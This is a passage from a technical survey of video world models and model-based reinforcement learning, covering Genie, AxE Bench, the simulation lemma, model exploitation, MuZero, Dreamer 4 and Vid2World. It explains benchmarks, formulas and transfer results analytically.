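The last row comes from DeepMind's own pages. Gangwar (2026), in *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move*, gives a different figure of up to two minutes for how long Genie 4 can keep a scene consistent, double Genie 3's limit. The two figures may measure different things, since Genie 3 could run for several minutes but its visual memory went back only about one minute.

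Genie 3's memory consists of its earlier frames. Some other methods build an explicit three-dimensional model of a scene, so a tree stays where it is when the camera turns away. Genie 3 has to recover the tree from its past output, and a minute of that output at 24 frames per second is as many as 1,440 frames. Parker-Holder and Fruchter note that errors tend to build up during this process. The model can also lose information that no recent frame shows, such as whether the player picked up a key several minutes ago.

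According to Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* page, details and objects can still shift or vanish. This is more noticeable in long sessions, after several complex edits, and when the player moves around the scene. Interactions between several independent characters also remain difficult.

### What the Gemini models contribute

According to Google DeepMind, the Gemini Omni model grounds Genie 4's simulations in how the real world looks and behaves, while other Gemini models do the reasoning that helps keep events coherent. In one arrangement Gangwar describes, Gemini 3.8 Flash breaks a complicated request into steps, monitors the scene as Genie 4 generates it, and revises the steps if the user interferes.

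Combining a language model with a video generator may make the simulation more accurate, because the language model can work out that a door should stay locked even if the video generator would have opened it. But it also makes demonstrations harder to interpret. When DeepMind tested Genie 3 with SIMA, an agent that follows instructions in 3D worlds, Genie 3 received only the agent's movements, not its goal, so it couldn't simply draw the goal being achieved. In DeepMind's robotics example for Genie 4, a Gemini model writes a plan for the robot and passes the steps to Genie 4 as captions. If the robot then succeeds on screen, it may be because the captions described success. Dreamer 4 avoids a similar problem by hiding the agent's task from the part of the network that predicts frames.

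Typed events also have limited value for planning, because an agent in the scene can't open a door by typing that it opens, as a user can. Parker-Holder and Fruchter acknowledge that typed events are not necessarily the agent's own actions, and that an agent can directly perform only a limited range of actions.

DeepMind's pages on Genie 3 and Genie 4 give no parameter counts, training data or test scores, and the Genie 4 page doesn't describe the architecture. When Huang and colleagues checked official releases in August 2026, they found no public weights, code or data for Genie 3. Outsiders with access can test how Genie 4 behaves, but they can't tell how much a scene differs from the model's training video.

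### Start images unlike the training data

SolarWM is more open about its data, which consists of about 1.43 million clips from ten collections covering real places, computer-generated scenes and games. Huang and colleagues can therefore say more about what is unusual for their models. They used two image generators, GPT Image 2 and Krea, to create starting pictures with features that were uncommon in those clips, such as surreal geometry, odd combinations of materials and illustrated styles.

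They then sent the camera along several paths from each picture, going forwards, sideways, around a corner or in a curve. Using several paths helps separate whether the model can handle the picture from whether it follows the control. In the published frames, the 5-billion-parameter model mostly kept the style, colours and main objects of the starting picture, and it filled in stairs, rooms and cliffs that the picture hadn't shown. Some of these videos lasted for minutes, but the hour-long one started from a real frame similar to the training data.

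Huang and colleagues show these results as sample frames, without scores. Such frames can reveal some failures, such as a picture that dissolves into noise, a camera that turns the wrong way, or a room that has changed when the camera returns to it. But they can't reveal a wrong prediction about what lies around the corner of an invented building, because any plausible room is acceptable.

The demonstration also tests very little cause and effect, because the camera path was the only input that changed during a video. More than a third of the clips in the collection are copies from which Huang and colleagues had removed people and vehicles, because these move in ways that the camera doesn't explain. This is sensible for learning camera control, but it also removes many examples of one thing acting on another. SolarWM's results are good evidence that a model can move a camera through an unfamiliar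 picture, but they provide little evidence about whether it could predict the effects of an action within that picture, such as somebody pulling out the bottom brick of a wall.

### AxE Bench

Testing whether a model predicts consequences correctly requires recordings of what really happened. Benchmarks such as Physics-IQ already test whether generated videos are physically plausible, but Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *AxE* that a varied set of scenes doesn't show which change caused a model to fail. Their benchmark, published that November, therefore pairs each original scene with versions that differ in stated ways. In one original, a person moves a marker while keeping it wrapped in a towel. The variants change the action (the person removes the marker from the wrapping), the material (paper instead of a towel), or both.

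The benchmark contains 1,103 recordings. In 939 of them, people handle everyday objects in front of a fixed, handheld or head-mounted camera, and the other 164 show simulated robot arms. They form 981 pairs, built around 144 original scenes. The differences fall under eight factors:

- On the agent's side, a variant can change who acts, what the action is, how the agent carries it out (its direction or size, for example), or the order of the steps.
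- On the environment's side, it can change the objects, their starting arrangement, the physical conditions such as friction or mass, or the camera.

Xu and colleagues gave twenty video models the first frame of a real recording and a text prompt. Seven of the models also received a camera path. A vision-language model then listed the events in each generated video and in the real recording, with start and end times, and used an object-tracking program to check doubtful details.

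Two events match in time if the period they share is at least half of the total period they cover. An event from 2 to 4 seconds matches one from 2.5 to 4.5 seconds, because they share 1.5 of 2.5 seconds, or 60%. A language model then judges whether the two descriptions agree on the object, action, direction and outcome. With N_r real events and N_g generated ones, the scores are:

Timing = 2 × (events matched in time) / (N_r + N_g)
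Content = share of the time-matched events that also agree in content
Fidelity = 2 × (events matched in both time and content) / (N_r + N_g)

Timing, Content and Fidelity are all multiplied by 100. If each video has four events, and three pairs match in time but only one of those also matches in content, Timing is 75, Content is 33 and Fidelity is 25.

Stability compares the Fidelity f of each variant v with that of its original o:

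Stability = 1 − Σ|f(v) − f(o)| / Σ(f(v) + f(o))

Suppose a model scores 30 on an original and 10 on its variant, then 0 on a second original and 20 on its variant. Stability is low even though originals and variants both average 15, because it is calculated from the differences within each pair. Those differences add up to 40 and the scores to 60, so Stability is 1 − 40/60, or 0.33. The AxE Score is Fidelity multiplied by Stability, in this case 5.

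| Model | Fidelity | Timing | Content | Stability | AxE Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 3.0 | 13.01 | 49.71 | 26.16 | 0.55 | 7.10 |
| HappyHorse 1.1 | 12.55 | 52.92 | 23.72 | 0.54 | 6.79 |
| Kling 4.0 | 12.26 | 49.92 | 24.56 | 0.49 | 5.98 |
| Seedance 2.5 | 12.22 | 52.26 | 23.38 | 0.42 | 5.12 |
| MiniMax H3 | 10.06 | 52.04 | 19.30 | 0.39 | 3.97 |
| LTX-2.5 | 5.59 | 41.06 | 13.61 | 0.35 | 1.93 |
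| AlayaWorld (with camera path) | 4.45 | 32.32 | 13.78 | 0.24 | 1.09 |
| Cosmos 3 Nano | 1.48 | 42.19 | 3.52 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Evoke Turbo (with camera path) | 0.68 | 42.98 | 1.54 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The other eleven models scored below 3 on Fidelity. None of the twenty was a Genie model. Typical mistakes included a marker that turned into a second spoon and a hand that touched every block in a row instead of pushing the first.

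Generated events matched real ones in timing far more often than in content, but high Timing scores are probably easy to get. A short clip has room for only a few events, so many will overlap with real ones whatever they show. Cosmos 3 Nano got almost nothing right, yet its Timing score was only about ten points below those of the best models.

Evoke Turbo followed the requested camera path more accurately than any other model but had the lowest Fidelity. Accurate camera movement, which SolarWM's demonstrations show, is therefore a poor guide to whether the events in a video are right.

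### How much do the AxE scores show?

A first frame and a prompt usually allow several correct futures. If the prompt asks for two blocks to be stacked, a person might use either hand, pause first, or pick up the blocks in either order. AxE Bench compares each video with a single recording, so it can mark a valid alternative as wrong. The score of a second real recording of the same task would be a useful baseline, but Xu and colleagues' main results don't include one. A Fidelity of 13 out of 100 therefore doesn't mean that 87% of the events were impossible or contrary to the instructions.

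The scores are better for comparing models. People who watched pairs of generated videos alongside the real one ranked nine models in nearly the same order as the Fidelity scores (rank correlation 0.90). None of the standard measures of picture quality, motion or plausibility that Xu and colleagues tried had a correlation above 0.44. The language model's decisions about whether two events matched agreed with human decisions 87% of the time.

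A second test suggests how much comparing each video with a single recording affects the scores. Xu and colleagues added 884 variants to WBench, a benchmark in which a model follows several instructions in a row. WBench has no real recordings, so they judged each event against the instruction. Kling 4.0 scored 65.9 for Content, compared with 24.6 on the recordings, and 27.8 for Fidelity, compared with 12.3. The tasks also differ, so the change in scoring can't explain the whole gap. But when any correct execution of the instruction counted, the best models got the content right more than half the time.

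The models' ranking also changed. Among models that take a camera path, AlayaWorld had the highest Fidelity on the recordings and the lowest on the extended WBench. A single benchmark is therefore weak evidence about which interactive model is best in general.

Stability needs similar caution because video generators start from random noise, so a model can succeed once and fail the next time on exactly the same scene. If a model gets every event right in a share p of its videos and none in the rest, purely by chance, its Stability will be about p even if the changes between scenes have no effect. Wan 3.0's Stability of 0.55 is much higher than we would expect from its Fidelity of 13% under this simple assumption, so its successes must be concentrated in particular tasks. To measure how much the changes themselves hurt, researchers would need to generate the same scene twice and compare the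 outcomes. The main results don't include that comparison either.

The benchmark also covers some kinds of novelty much better than others. Of the 981 pairs, 637 change the starting arrangement and 559 change the camera, but only 10 change the physical conditions (a pair can count under several factors). The scores therefore provide almost no evidence about transfer to different friction or mass, which experiments with simulated balls and pendulums test more directly. Nobody outside the companies knows what most of these models were trained on, so the original scenes may be as new to them as the variants.

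### Accidents that don't happen

Peddi, Shanmugam and colleagues (2026), in *Dreaming in Distribution*, reduced the problem of several valid futures by choosing moments when the outcome was nearly settled. They collected 1,487 clips of real mishaps, mostly falls and spills from the OOPS collection, and some cooking errors. People marked when the accident in each clip became unavoidable, such as when a running child starts to stumble. When two people marked the same 100 clips, their answers differed by an average of 0.03 seconds. The generator received the video up to the marked point and had to continue it.

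For videos from a smaller set of 510 clips, human reviewers then judged whether the continuation showed the same event as the real video. The percentages exclude cases they couldn't decide. The generators ran once without a hint and once with a written warning of what was about to go wrong. A multimodal language model wrote the warning after seeing only the part of the video before the accident.

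| Generator | Same event, no hint | Same event, with hint |
|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.7 | 14.0% | 62.2% |
| Cosmos 3 Super | 10.0% | 16.2% |
| PixVerse | 8.3% | 9.3% |
| Wan-VACE | 6.8% | 19.4% |

Without a hint, the generators tended to return the scene to routine activity, so the stumbling child might keep running. Cosmos 3 Super may have done this partly because it used only the last 0.21 seconds of video before the cut, but Wan-VACE used up to 2.6 seconds and did no better.

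In the same reviews, without a hint, the scene and camera stayed consistent with the original in 70.6% of judgments, but no generator produced the right event in more than 14% of cases. Keeping an unfamiliar scene consistent is therefore little evidence that a model can predict what should happen in it.

The low rates may not be pure failure. Every clip in the collection ends in a mishap, though most wobbles in ordinary life don't. The annotators also saw the complete recordings, so some accidents may have looked less certain from the earlier frames alone. A model that correctly predicts a 30% chance of a fall should show a fall in only 30% of its videos. Still, rates of 7% to 14% seem too low for moments when people had marked the accident as unavoidable.

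These scenes also may not have been new to the generators. Peddi and colleagues use "out of distribution" to mean a departure from routine, and don't claim that the generators had never trained on similar accidents. If the generators had trained on them, the results would suggest a more serious weakness, because familiar accidents should be easier to predict.

The results on all 1,487 clips are less reliable because an automatic judge replaced the human reviewers. It agreed with them barely more than chance would predict on whether the event was the same. For Wan 2.7 with hints, it rated the event as correct in 13.2% of videos, compared with 62.2% for the human reviewers. On the full set, the automatic ratings show that hints raised the success rates of the two generators tested, Wan-VACE and Cosmos 3 Super, by only 2 to 5 percentage points.

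Wan 2.7's large improvement under human review is the most informative result because it suggests that the model's main problem is choosing the right outcome, not drawing it. The generator could draw a convincing accident when the text described one, and the video it had already received often contained the clues needed to write that description. However, the hint includes the expected consequence, so the language model has done part of the predicting. Genie 4 also combines a video generator with language models that plan events, which might help it in the same way, but DeepMind has not published a test of Genie 4 with and without Gemini.

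## Acting through a learned model, compared with the true MDP

A video generator that shows a stumbling child continuing to run produces an implausible clip, but the same kind of error reduces an agent's reward when the agent uses such a model to choose its actions. How much reward it loses depends on the size of the error, how far ahead the agent looks and which actions it considers.

### What a small error can cost

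The simulation lemma, a standard result in reinforcement learning, bounds the difference between a policy's value in the true MDP, V, and its value in the learned model, V̂. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) gives a short proof. The version here assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that the model predicts them correctly, so only its transition probabilities can be wrong.

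Let P(s′) and P̂(s′) be the true and learned probabilities of moving from state s to state s′ in one step under the policy. Suppose that in every state, the absolute differences between P and P̂ add up to at most ε. Subtracting one Bellman equation from the other gives:

V(s) − V̂(s) = γ Σₛ′ [P(s′) − P̂(s′)] V(s′) + γ Σₛ′ P̂(s′) [V(s′) − V̂(s′)]

The first sum is the effect of one wrong prediction when all later values are right. Every value lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), the total from earning 1 at every step. P and P̂ both add up to 1, so subtracting the midpoint of that range from every V(s′) leaves the sum unchanged. The adjusted values are at most 1/(2(1 − γ)) from zero, so this part is at most γε/(2(1 − γ)). The second sum averages the errors in later states, so it is at most γΔ, where Δ is the largest error in any state. Together:

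Δ ≤ γε/(2(1 − γ)) + γΔ, and therefore Δ ≤ γε/(2(1 − γ)²)

If ε = 0.01, the model puts half a percent of the probability in the wrong place. With that error and a discount factor of 0.9, the largest possible value is 10 and the bound is 0.45. A discount factor of 0.99 looks ten times further ahead, which raises the largest possible value to 100 and the bound to 49.5, 110 times as large.

Some of this is slack in the proof, which counts a new error at every step even after the prediction has already gone wrong. Lobel and Parr prove a tighter limit, which for correct rewards is:

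1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − ε/2))

This bound gives 0.43 and 33.1 for the same two cases, and no tighter bound is possible because some models have exactly this much error. Suppose a state gives a reward of 1 at every step forever, but the model gives the agent a 0.5% chance per step of moving permanently to a state with no reward. At a discount of 0.99, the true value is 100 and the model's estimate is 66.9, which is 33.1 below the true value.

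These limits apply to one fixed policy. An agent that picks the policy with the highest estimated value under its model can lose twice as much, because the estimate may be too low for the policy that is really best and too high for the one the agent picks.

### Why the error must be small everywhere

The lemma assumes that the error is at most ε in every state and for every action, including those that never occur in the training data. Training in one environment doesn't guarantee this in another. In the ring-shaped corridor with a movable wall, a model trained before the wall moves could have no error. After the move, three of its eight transitions are wrong, each with a summed difference of 2, the largest possible. ε must then be 2, and the lemma rules out almost nothing.

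How much return the agent actually loses to the model's errors depends on where it goes. When the agent starts in cell A, the old model predicts a value of 0.729, but the agent pushes against the new wall and earns 0. When it starts in cell D, next to the goal, the model predicts 1 and the agent earns 1, because its path avoids the faulty transitions.

Other versions of the lemma take this into account. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) averages the error over the states and actions that the policy visits in the model. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) measures the error on the training data and adds a term for how far the new policy departs from the one that collected the data. Both versions are more useful than the original when the behaviour and environment are both familiar. In a new environment, however, the old data no longer measure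 the error, and an agent can't calculate the average without trying some transitions there.

### Plans that look too good

Planning with a learned model also makes the model's errors matter more. Suppose an agent compares 1,000 plans that are all worth 0.5, and the model's estimates have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The estimates are right on average, but the agent will choose the plan with the highest estimate, which will typically be about 0.82. With a million plans, the highest estimate will be about 0.99. The true MDP has no such errors, so searching more plans can't lead to a worse choice.

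An agent trained or planning in a learned model may favor actions that work only because the model is wrong, which researchers call model exploitation. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) illustrates it with a maze in which the real route to the goal takes seven steps. A faulty model lets the agent pass through a wall and arrive in three, so a planner prefers the impossible route. Ha and Schmidhuber's controllers similarly found movements that made the model's fireballs vanish.

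*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a formal definition. A model is exploitable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that π is better in the real environment and π′ is better in the model:

J(π) > J(π′) and Ĵ(π′) > Ĵ(π)

J is a policy's expected reward in the environment and Ĵ is its expected reward in the model. If policies can change their behaviour over time, every imperfect model has a pair of policies that J and Ĵ rank in opposite orders, unless Ĵ ranks all policies exactly as J does or rates them all the same. This may matter little in practice, since the two policies may differ only slightly in value and a planner may never compare them. The paper also derives a planning horizon within which an agent can avoid a relaxed form of exploitation.

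The usual defences limit what the planner can do with a faulty model:

- Short rollouts give errors less time to build up. Zidan and colleagues describe this as a common approach.
- Replanning after every action lets real observations correct the model's state. *Dream-MPC* (2026) reports only small differences between predicted and actual rewards on a simulated swinging task, and suggests that replanning and a short horizon are the reasons.
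- Penalties for uncertainty lower the predicted reward wherever the model is unsure. A common way to measure this is to train several models and see where their predictions disagree.
- Staying close to the recorded behaviour keeps the agent where the model has data.
- Collecting more data corrects the model in the places where it is wrong.

Bhamidipaty and colleagues point out that penalties and staying close to the data also limit generalisation. A new environment worsens this trade-off, since an agent that avoids everything unfamiliar may not do anything useful there. Disagreement between models also can't reveal a hidden rule change, because models trained on the same games under the old rules will all confidently predict the old result.

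Bhamidipaty and colleagues propose repairing the model with human judgments. A person watches two imagined rollouts and picks the more realistic one, and training then adjusts the model so that it assigns the preferred rollout a higher probability. If ℓ is the sum of the log-probabilities that the model gives to a rollout's transitions, the predicted chance that a person prefers rollout 1 to rollout 2 is:

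1/(1 + e^−(ℓ₁ − ℓ₂))

Suppose the seven-step route has ℓ = −4 and the route through the wall has ℓ = −2. The model then predicts only a 12% chance that a person will call the seven-step route more realistic, so if a person does, the correction is large. People have to be asked which rollout is more realistic, because someone asked which is more successful might choose the route through the wall.

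This kind of feedback contains little information. In simple grid games, with labels from a program that knew the true transitions, learning from scratch took about a million comparisons to reach an error similar to that of learning from 1,000 recorded transitions. Repairing an existing model took far fewer comparisons. In 10-by-10 mazes, 1,600 comparisons raised the share of correct transitions from 87.6% to 97.2% when the program chose rollouts from places where the model was uncertain, and to 93.2% when it chose them evenly. People can spot an agent walking through a wall, but they couldn't tell from a rollout alone which key opens a door in an unfamiliar game.

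### MuZero

MuZero, the 2019 successor to AlphaZero, doesn't predict frames at all. It keeps AlphaZero's tree search but replaces the simulator with three learned functions:

- s⁰ = h(o₁, …, oₜ) turns the observations so far into a latent state.
- rᵏ, sᵏ = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ) takes a latent state and a possible action, and predicts the reward and the next latent state.
- pᵏ, vᵏ = f(sᵏ) predicts the probabilities of the next moves and the value of the state, as AlphaZero's network does.

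For training, MuZero takes a stretch of real play and feeds the real actions into g for five steps. At the starting state and after each step, it compares its predictions with what happened:

L = Σₖ [ℓ(reward) + ℓ(value) + ℓ(moves)]

The reward target is the reward the game gave. The value target is the final result in board games, and the sum of the next few rewards plus an estimate of the rest in Atari. The target for the moves is how often the search visited each one. The loss does not require the latent state to match the true state or to contain enough information to redraw the frame.

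In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go, using 800 simulations per move. In Go, its learned model was good enough for much deeper searches than those used in training. With ten seconds per move, about 100 times the search time used in training, MuZero still kept pace with AlphaZero, which searches with a perfect model. In Atari, its performance stopped improving at about 100 simulations per move, probably because its model was less accurate than in Go. Its median normalized score across 57 Atari games was still 2,041%, where random play scores 0% and a human tester scores 100%.

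MuZero searches without the game's rules. Inside the search tree, it has no list of legal moves and doesn't stop when the game ends. It learns to give very low probabilities to moves that never occur in its training games, and to keep predicting the same value after a game is over.

MuZero learns by playing the real game, which still supplies the rules during training. The board-game version trains on its most recent million games and gets the legal moves for the current position from the game. For Atari, MuZero used 20 billion frames, which is more than ten years of continuous play. Playing the real game also protects MuZero from model exploitation. If the search relies on an error in the model, MuZero plays the bad move in a real game, records the result and trains on it. An agent that learns from a fixed collection of video doesn't get this correction.

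If castling were banned, AlphaZero's search would follow the new rule immediately. MuZero's search would exclude castling only from the current position, where the game provides the list of legal moves, and could still include castling two moves later. Correcting this would require more training on new games.

### How much play one game requires

MuZero Reanalyze, a version of MuZero, learns from far less experience. It repeatedly reruns its search on old games with the latest network to produce better training targets. With 200 million frames per game, or about 39 days of play, its median score was 731% of the human level.

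The usual test of learning from limited play is Atari 100k, which allows an agent 100,000 actions, or about two hours of play, in each of 26 games. IRIS, the agent that predicts frames as tokens, reached an average of 105% of the human score in 2022, and the diffusion-based DIAMOND reached 146% in 2024. A few very high scores raise these averages, and IRIS beat the human score in only ten of the 26 games. The results show that a world model can learn a single game quickly, but they don't measure transfer, because each agent is trained and tested on the same game.

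### What a value-equivalent model leaves out

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, explain why a model like MuZero's can plan well without predicting everything. Planning uses a model only to calculate Bellman updates. For a policy π and a function v that gives each state a value, the update is:

(T_π v)(s) = E[r(s, a) + γ v(s′)]

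In a Bellman update, the action a comes from the policy and the next state s′ comes from the model. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of functions if they give the same Bellman update for every pairing of a policy and a function from those sets. An agent that uses only those policies and functions can plan equally well with either model.

In the original key-and-door game, the blue key does nothing, so holding it never affects the value of a state. A value-equivalent model can therefore merge every pair of states that differ only in whether the agent holds the key. This reduces the number of states from 400 to 200 without changing the best route to the goal.

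Now suppose the point comes from carrying the blue key back to the start. The merged model can't represent whether the agent is carrying that key, so it can't plan for this goal even with a new reward function. The same problem arises if the goal stays the same but the blue key now opens the door. A model that predicts whole frames would at least have learned that the blue key disappears from the floor when the agent walks onto it.

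Grimm and colleagues prove that as the sets of policies and functions grow, fewer models qualify as value-equivalent. If the sets include every policy and function, only the true model is left. In a game with 400 states and five actions, five sufficiently different policies and 400 sufficiently different functions are enough to determine every transition probability. A model can therefore safely leave things out only if its designers know how the agent will use it. Zhu separates the environment from the task so that one set of dynamics can serve many tasks, and a value-equivalent model partly loses that advantage.

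*Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) analyses MuZero's training in terms of value equivalence, but MuZero doesn't fully achieve it in practice. In *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), He, Moerland and colleagues trained MuZero agents on Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a cart), Lunar Lander (landing a spacecraft) and the Atari game Breakout. Even for the agent's own policy, the model's value estimates became less accurate as the planning horizon grew. The errors were larger for action sequences the agent was unlikely to choose. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training also misjudged the better policies that the same agent learned later.

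He et al. then had the search start by treating all actions equally, instead of favouring those the policy network preferred. To isolate the model's contribution, they also replaced the value network with random rollouts. In Cart Pole, this search did much worse with the learned model than with the true simulator. In Lunar Lander and Breakout, it failed completely with the learned model.

The policy network therefore saves time and also keeps the search close to familiar actions, where the model is more accurate. This makes the search less likely to exploit the model's errors. But a new goal may require unfamiliar actions, which the policy network steers the search away from and the model predicts poorly. These experiments used three simple environments without randomness, and MuZero's strong results with deeper search in Go suggest that the problem is less severe in some games.

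### New levels and new tasks

In *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models*, Anand, Walker and colleagues (2021) tested how well MuZero transfers. To test transfer to new layouts, they trained on 500 levels of each of the 16 Procgen games and tested on levels the agent had never played. They compared MuZero with a similar agent that used Q-learning, a model-free method, and with versions of MuZero given an extra training signal. Scores in each game range from 0, the lowest possible, to 1, the highest.

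| Agent | Average score on unseen levels |
|---|---|
| Q-learning, no model | 0.36 |
| Q-learning, with a model trained alongside but not used for planning | 0.45 |
| MuZero | 0.50 |
| MuZero, also trained to redraw frames | 0.57 |
| MuZero, also trained to recognise which frames follow from the current one | 0.63 |
| MuZero, also trained to predict its own later latent states | 0.64 |

Learning a model helped even when the agent didn't plan with it, and planning helped further. The extra training signals, which don't depend on rewards, improved the score more than planning did. In the maze game Chaser, MuZero's latent state stopped encoding the player's position within five predicted steps, while the version trained to reconstruct frames still encoded it. This is evidence against the idea that a model needs to represent only what predicts reward. In varied levels, rewards alone may be too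 weak a signal even for learning what matters to the task.

The extra signals barely helped when the agent trained on only ten levels, but helped a lot when it trained on 100 or more. So variety in training mattered here, as it did in the tests of new wall positions and combinations of falling objects.

To study transfer to new tasks, Anand and colleagues used Meta-World, a set of 50 simulated tasks for a robot arm, such as picking up or pushing an object. The arm and its physics stay the same across tasks, but the reward changes. They trained agents on 10 or 45 tasks and tested them on others.

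| | Q-learning | MuZero | MuZero, also redrawing frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on 10 tasks: success on those tasks | 85.2% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
| New tasks, no further training | 6.8% | 26.5% | 25.0% |
| New tasks, after 10 million more steps | 80.1% | 94.1% | 97.5% |
| Trained on 45 tasks: success on those tasks | 55.9% | 77.2% | 74.9% |
| New tasks, no further training | 10.8% | 17.7% | 18.5% |
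| New tasks, after 10 million more steps | 78.1% | 76.7% | 81.7% |

Success fell sharply on new tasks, and reconstructing frames made little difference. With further training, the agents did well and learned faster than agents trained from scratch. Anand and colleagues call this weak positive transfer.

Anand and colleagues suggest several explanations for the low scores. The training data came from an agent pursuing the old tasks, so it may have included little of what the new ones required. The model may also have represented features that mattered for the old rewards at the expense of others, as value equivalence theory would predict. But even an agent with a perfect model of the arm has to find out what earns the reward, and they think this may have been the main obstacle. We therefore can't tell from the low scores how much of the problem lay in the model.

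### Diamonds without playing the game

MuZero could correct its mistakes by playing, but Dreamer 4's agent had to learn from a fixed set of recordings and took no actions in the real game until its final test. Hafner and colleagues asked it to find diamonds in Minecraft, which takes experienced players about 20 minutes and 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. The agent first has to collect wood, make a series of better tools and dig deep underground.

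The recordings were the ones used to train the world model, and they came with a log of events, such as obtaining an item. Hafner and colleagues used the events to define 20 tasks, each with a reward for completing it. They then added three outputs to the world model: a policy, a reward predictor and a value estimate. The policy first learned to imitate the recorded players. After that, it improved through imagination training, which means reinforcement learning on rollouts of the world model:

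1. Start from a real clip in the recordings and choose a task.
2. Let the policy choose an action and the world model generate the next latent frame, and repeat this to produce a rollout.
3. Predict the reward at each step, and use the value estimate for rewards beyond the end of the rollout.
4. Compare the resulting total R with the value v that the agent expected. If R − v is zero or positive, make the chosen action more likely in that situation. If it is negative, make the action less likely.
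5. Penalise the policy for moving away from the one that imitates the players.

If D⁺ and D⁻ are the imagined steps with better and worse results than expected, the loss for the policy is:

L = −½ · mean over D⁺ of ln π(a | s) + ½ · mean over D⁻ of ln π(a | s) + 0.3 · mean KL(π ‖ π_imitation)

The last term guards against model exploitation by discouraging the policy from choosing actions that the recorded players would rarely choose. The world model's main network stays fixed during this stage.

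Hafner and colleagues tested the agent in 1,000 episodes of 60 minutes, each starting with an empty inventory in a randomly generated world. The agent made a stone pickaxe in more than 90% of episodes, made an iron pickaxe in 29%, and found diamonds in 0.7%. An agent based on Google's vision-language model Gemma 3 and trained to imitate the same recordings made an iron pickaxe in 11%. Imagination training also improved on Dreamer 4's own imitation policy, with larger gains for the harder items, and the agent reached them sooner.

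Dreamer 4 was the first agent to find diamonds in Minecraft without playing the game during training. The simulation lemma couldn't have predicted this success, because at Dreamer 4's discount of 0.997, even a transition error of 0.01 makes the standard bound on the value error larger than the largest possible value. The lemma describes the worst case, and most errors in a model do much less harm.

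Still, 0.7% is a low success rate, and during the test the agent received a fixed sequence of tasks leading to diamonds, so it didn't have to work out which tools it needed. That guidance probably mattered a lot, since a discount of 0.997 gives little weight to rewards more than a minute or so away. The agent also depended on recorded actions and event logs, which most internet video doesn't have. By comparison, DreamerV3 learned to find diamonds from about 1,400 hours of its own play, without human recordings, though with a simpler set of actions for making tools.

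The agent couldn't have memorised where to find wood or iron, because the worlds were random, so this is a test of new layouts. The blocks, recipes, physics and controls were the same as in the recordings, so the test doesn't show what would happen if the rules changed, for example if an iron pickaxe required gold.

### The three approaches compared

The table compares a planner that has the true MDP with agents that use the two kinds of learned model. The learned models are not retrained unless noted.

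| | True MDP | Model learned by interaction | Model learned from video |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it needs | Exact rules and rewards, or a simulator, and enough computation to search | Many actions in the real environment, with rewards | Varied recordings, usually some action labels, and a reward or goal picture |
| Where errors enter | Mistakes in the written rules, or too little search | States and actions the agent rarely tried, and long rollouts | The same places, plus actions the recorded people never took and facts the frames don't show |
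| How it corrects errors | Somebody edits the rules | The agent acts on a bad prediction, sees the result and trains on it | It can't, unless it receives new recordings or starts to interact |
| New layout | The planner works as before with the new map | Often works if training layouts varied, as with MuZero on Procgen | Often works if the parts are familiar, as with Dreamer 4 in random worlds |
| Hidden change of rules | The planner adapts as soon as somebody edits the table | Predictions are wrong until the agent has played under the new rules | Predictions are wrong until the model receives evidence of the new rules |
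| New goal | The planner needs only the new reward function | A model like MuZero's may lack the relevant facts and need retraining | The dynamics can carry over, but the agent needs a new reward or goal picture and may need a new policy |

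## Robots and vehicles in unfamiliar places

Nobody can give a robot an exact model of an unfamiliar kitchen, so robotics has a lot to gain from learned models. V-JEPA 2 used its model to plan each of a robot's movements in two unfamiliar laboratories. Video world models also have three uses that don't involve controlling a robot directly, and the most harmful type of prediction error is different for each use.

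| Use | What the model generates | Most harmful error |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Videos of the robot doing a task, for a policy to imitate | The robot or an object moves in a way that real ones can't |
| Practice | The results of a policy's own actions, with rewards | A failed attempt appears to succeed |
| Scoring policies before real trials | The results of several policies' actions | The model flatters one policy more than another |

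A model that always shows the robot succeeding could still be a good source of training data, because a policy that learns by imitation needs successful examples. But it would be useless for practice, since good and bad actions would earn the same reward, and for scoring, since every policy would get 100%. A model that halves every policy's success rate would still be useful for comparing policies, because its scores, though far too low, would rank them correctly.

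### Making a video generator obey commands

For practice and scoring, the model has to respond to individual robot commands, which an ordinary video generator can't do. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Vid2World*, converted DynamiCrafter, a generator with 1.1 billion parameters that had trained on internet video. As with SolarWM, the conversion has to stop later frames from influencing earlier ones. In DynamiCrafter's attention layers, which let frames exchange information, a mask that hides later frames is enough. Its convolution layers are harder to convert, because each one combines a frame's features z with those of its neighbours, using three learned weights:

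w₋₁zₜ₋₁ + w₀zₜ + w₁zₜ₊₁

Deleting the last term would discard part of what the generator had learned. Vid2World instead estimates the next frame's features by continuing the current trend, zₜ₊₁ ≈ 2zₜ − zₜ₋₁. Substituting this gives a layer that needs only the present and the past:

(w₋₁ − w₁)zₜ₋₁ + (w₀ + 2w₁)zₜ

If the weights are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 and a feature rises from 3 to 5 to 7, the original layer outputs 5.2. The new layer also outputs 5.2, without using the 7. Deleting the last term would give 3.1.

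The converted model then trains on recordings with actions, using diffusion forcing, as Dreamer 4 does. The program adds each action to the model's features for the frame that follows it, and drops 20% of the actions at random. The model therefore learns to predict a frame's noise both with the latest action (ε_a) and without it (ε_0). When generating, the program applies classifier-free guidance, as Genie 2 does:

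ε = (1 + λ)ε_a − λε_0

With λ = 1, guidance turns predictions of 0.5 with the action and 0.3 without it into 0.7. Too large a λ damages the picture. In short training runs on robot video, guidance improved the Fréchet video distance from 28.6 to 22.4. In the convolution layers, extrapolating the weight instead of deleting it helped less, improving the distance only from 29.4 to 28.6. A model with the same design but no pretraining had a distance of 1,769.

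Huang and colleagues trained a separate version for each of three domains. Training the robot version took about a week on four graphics cards.

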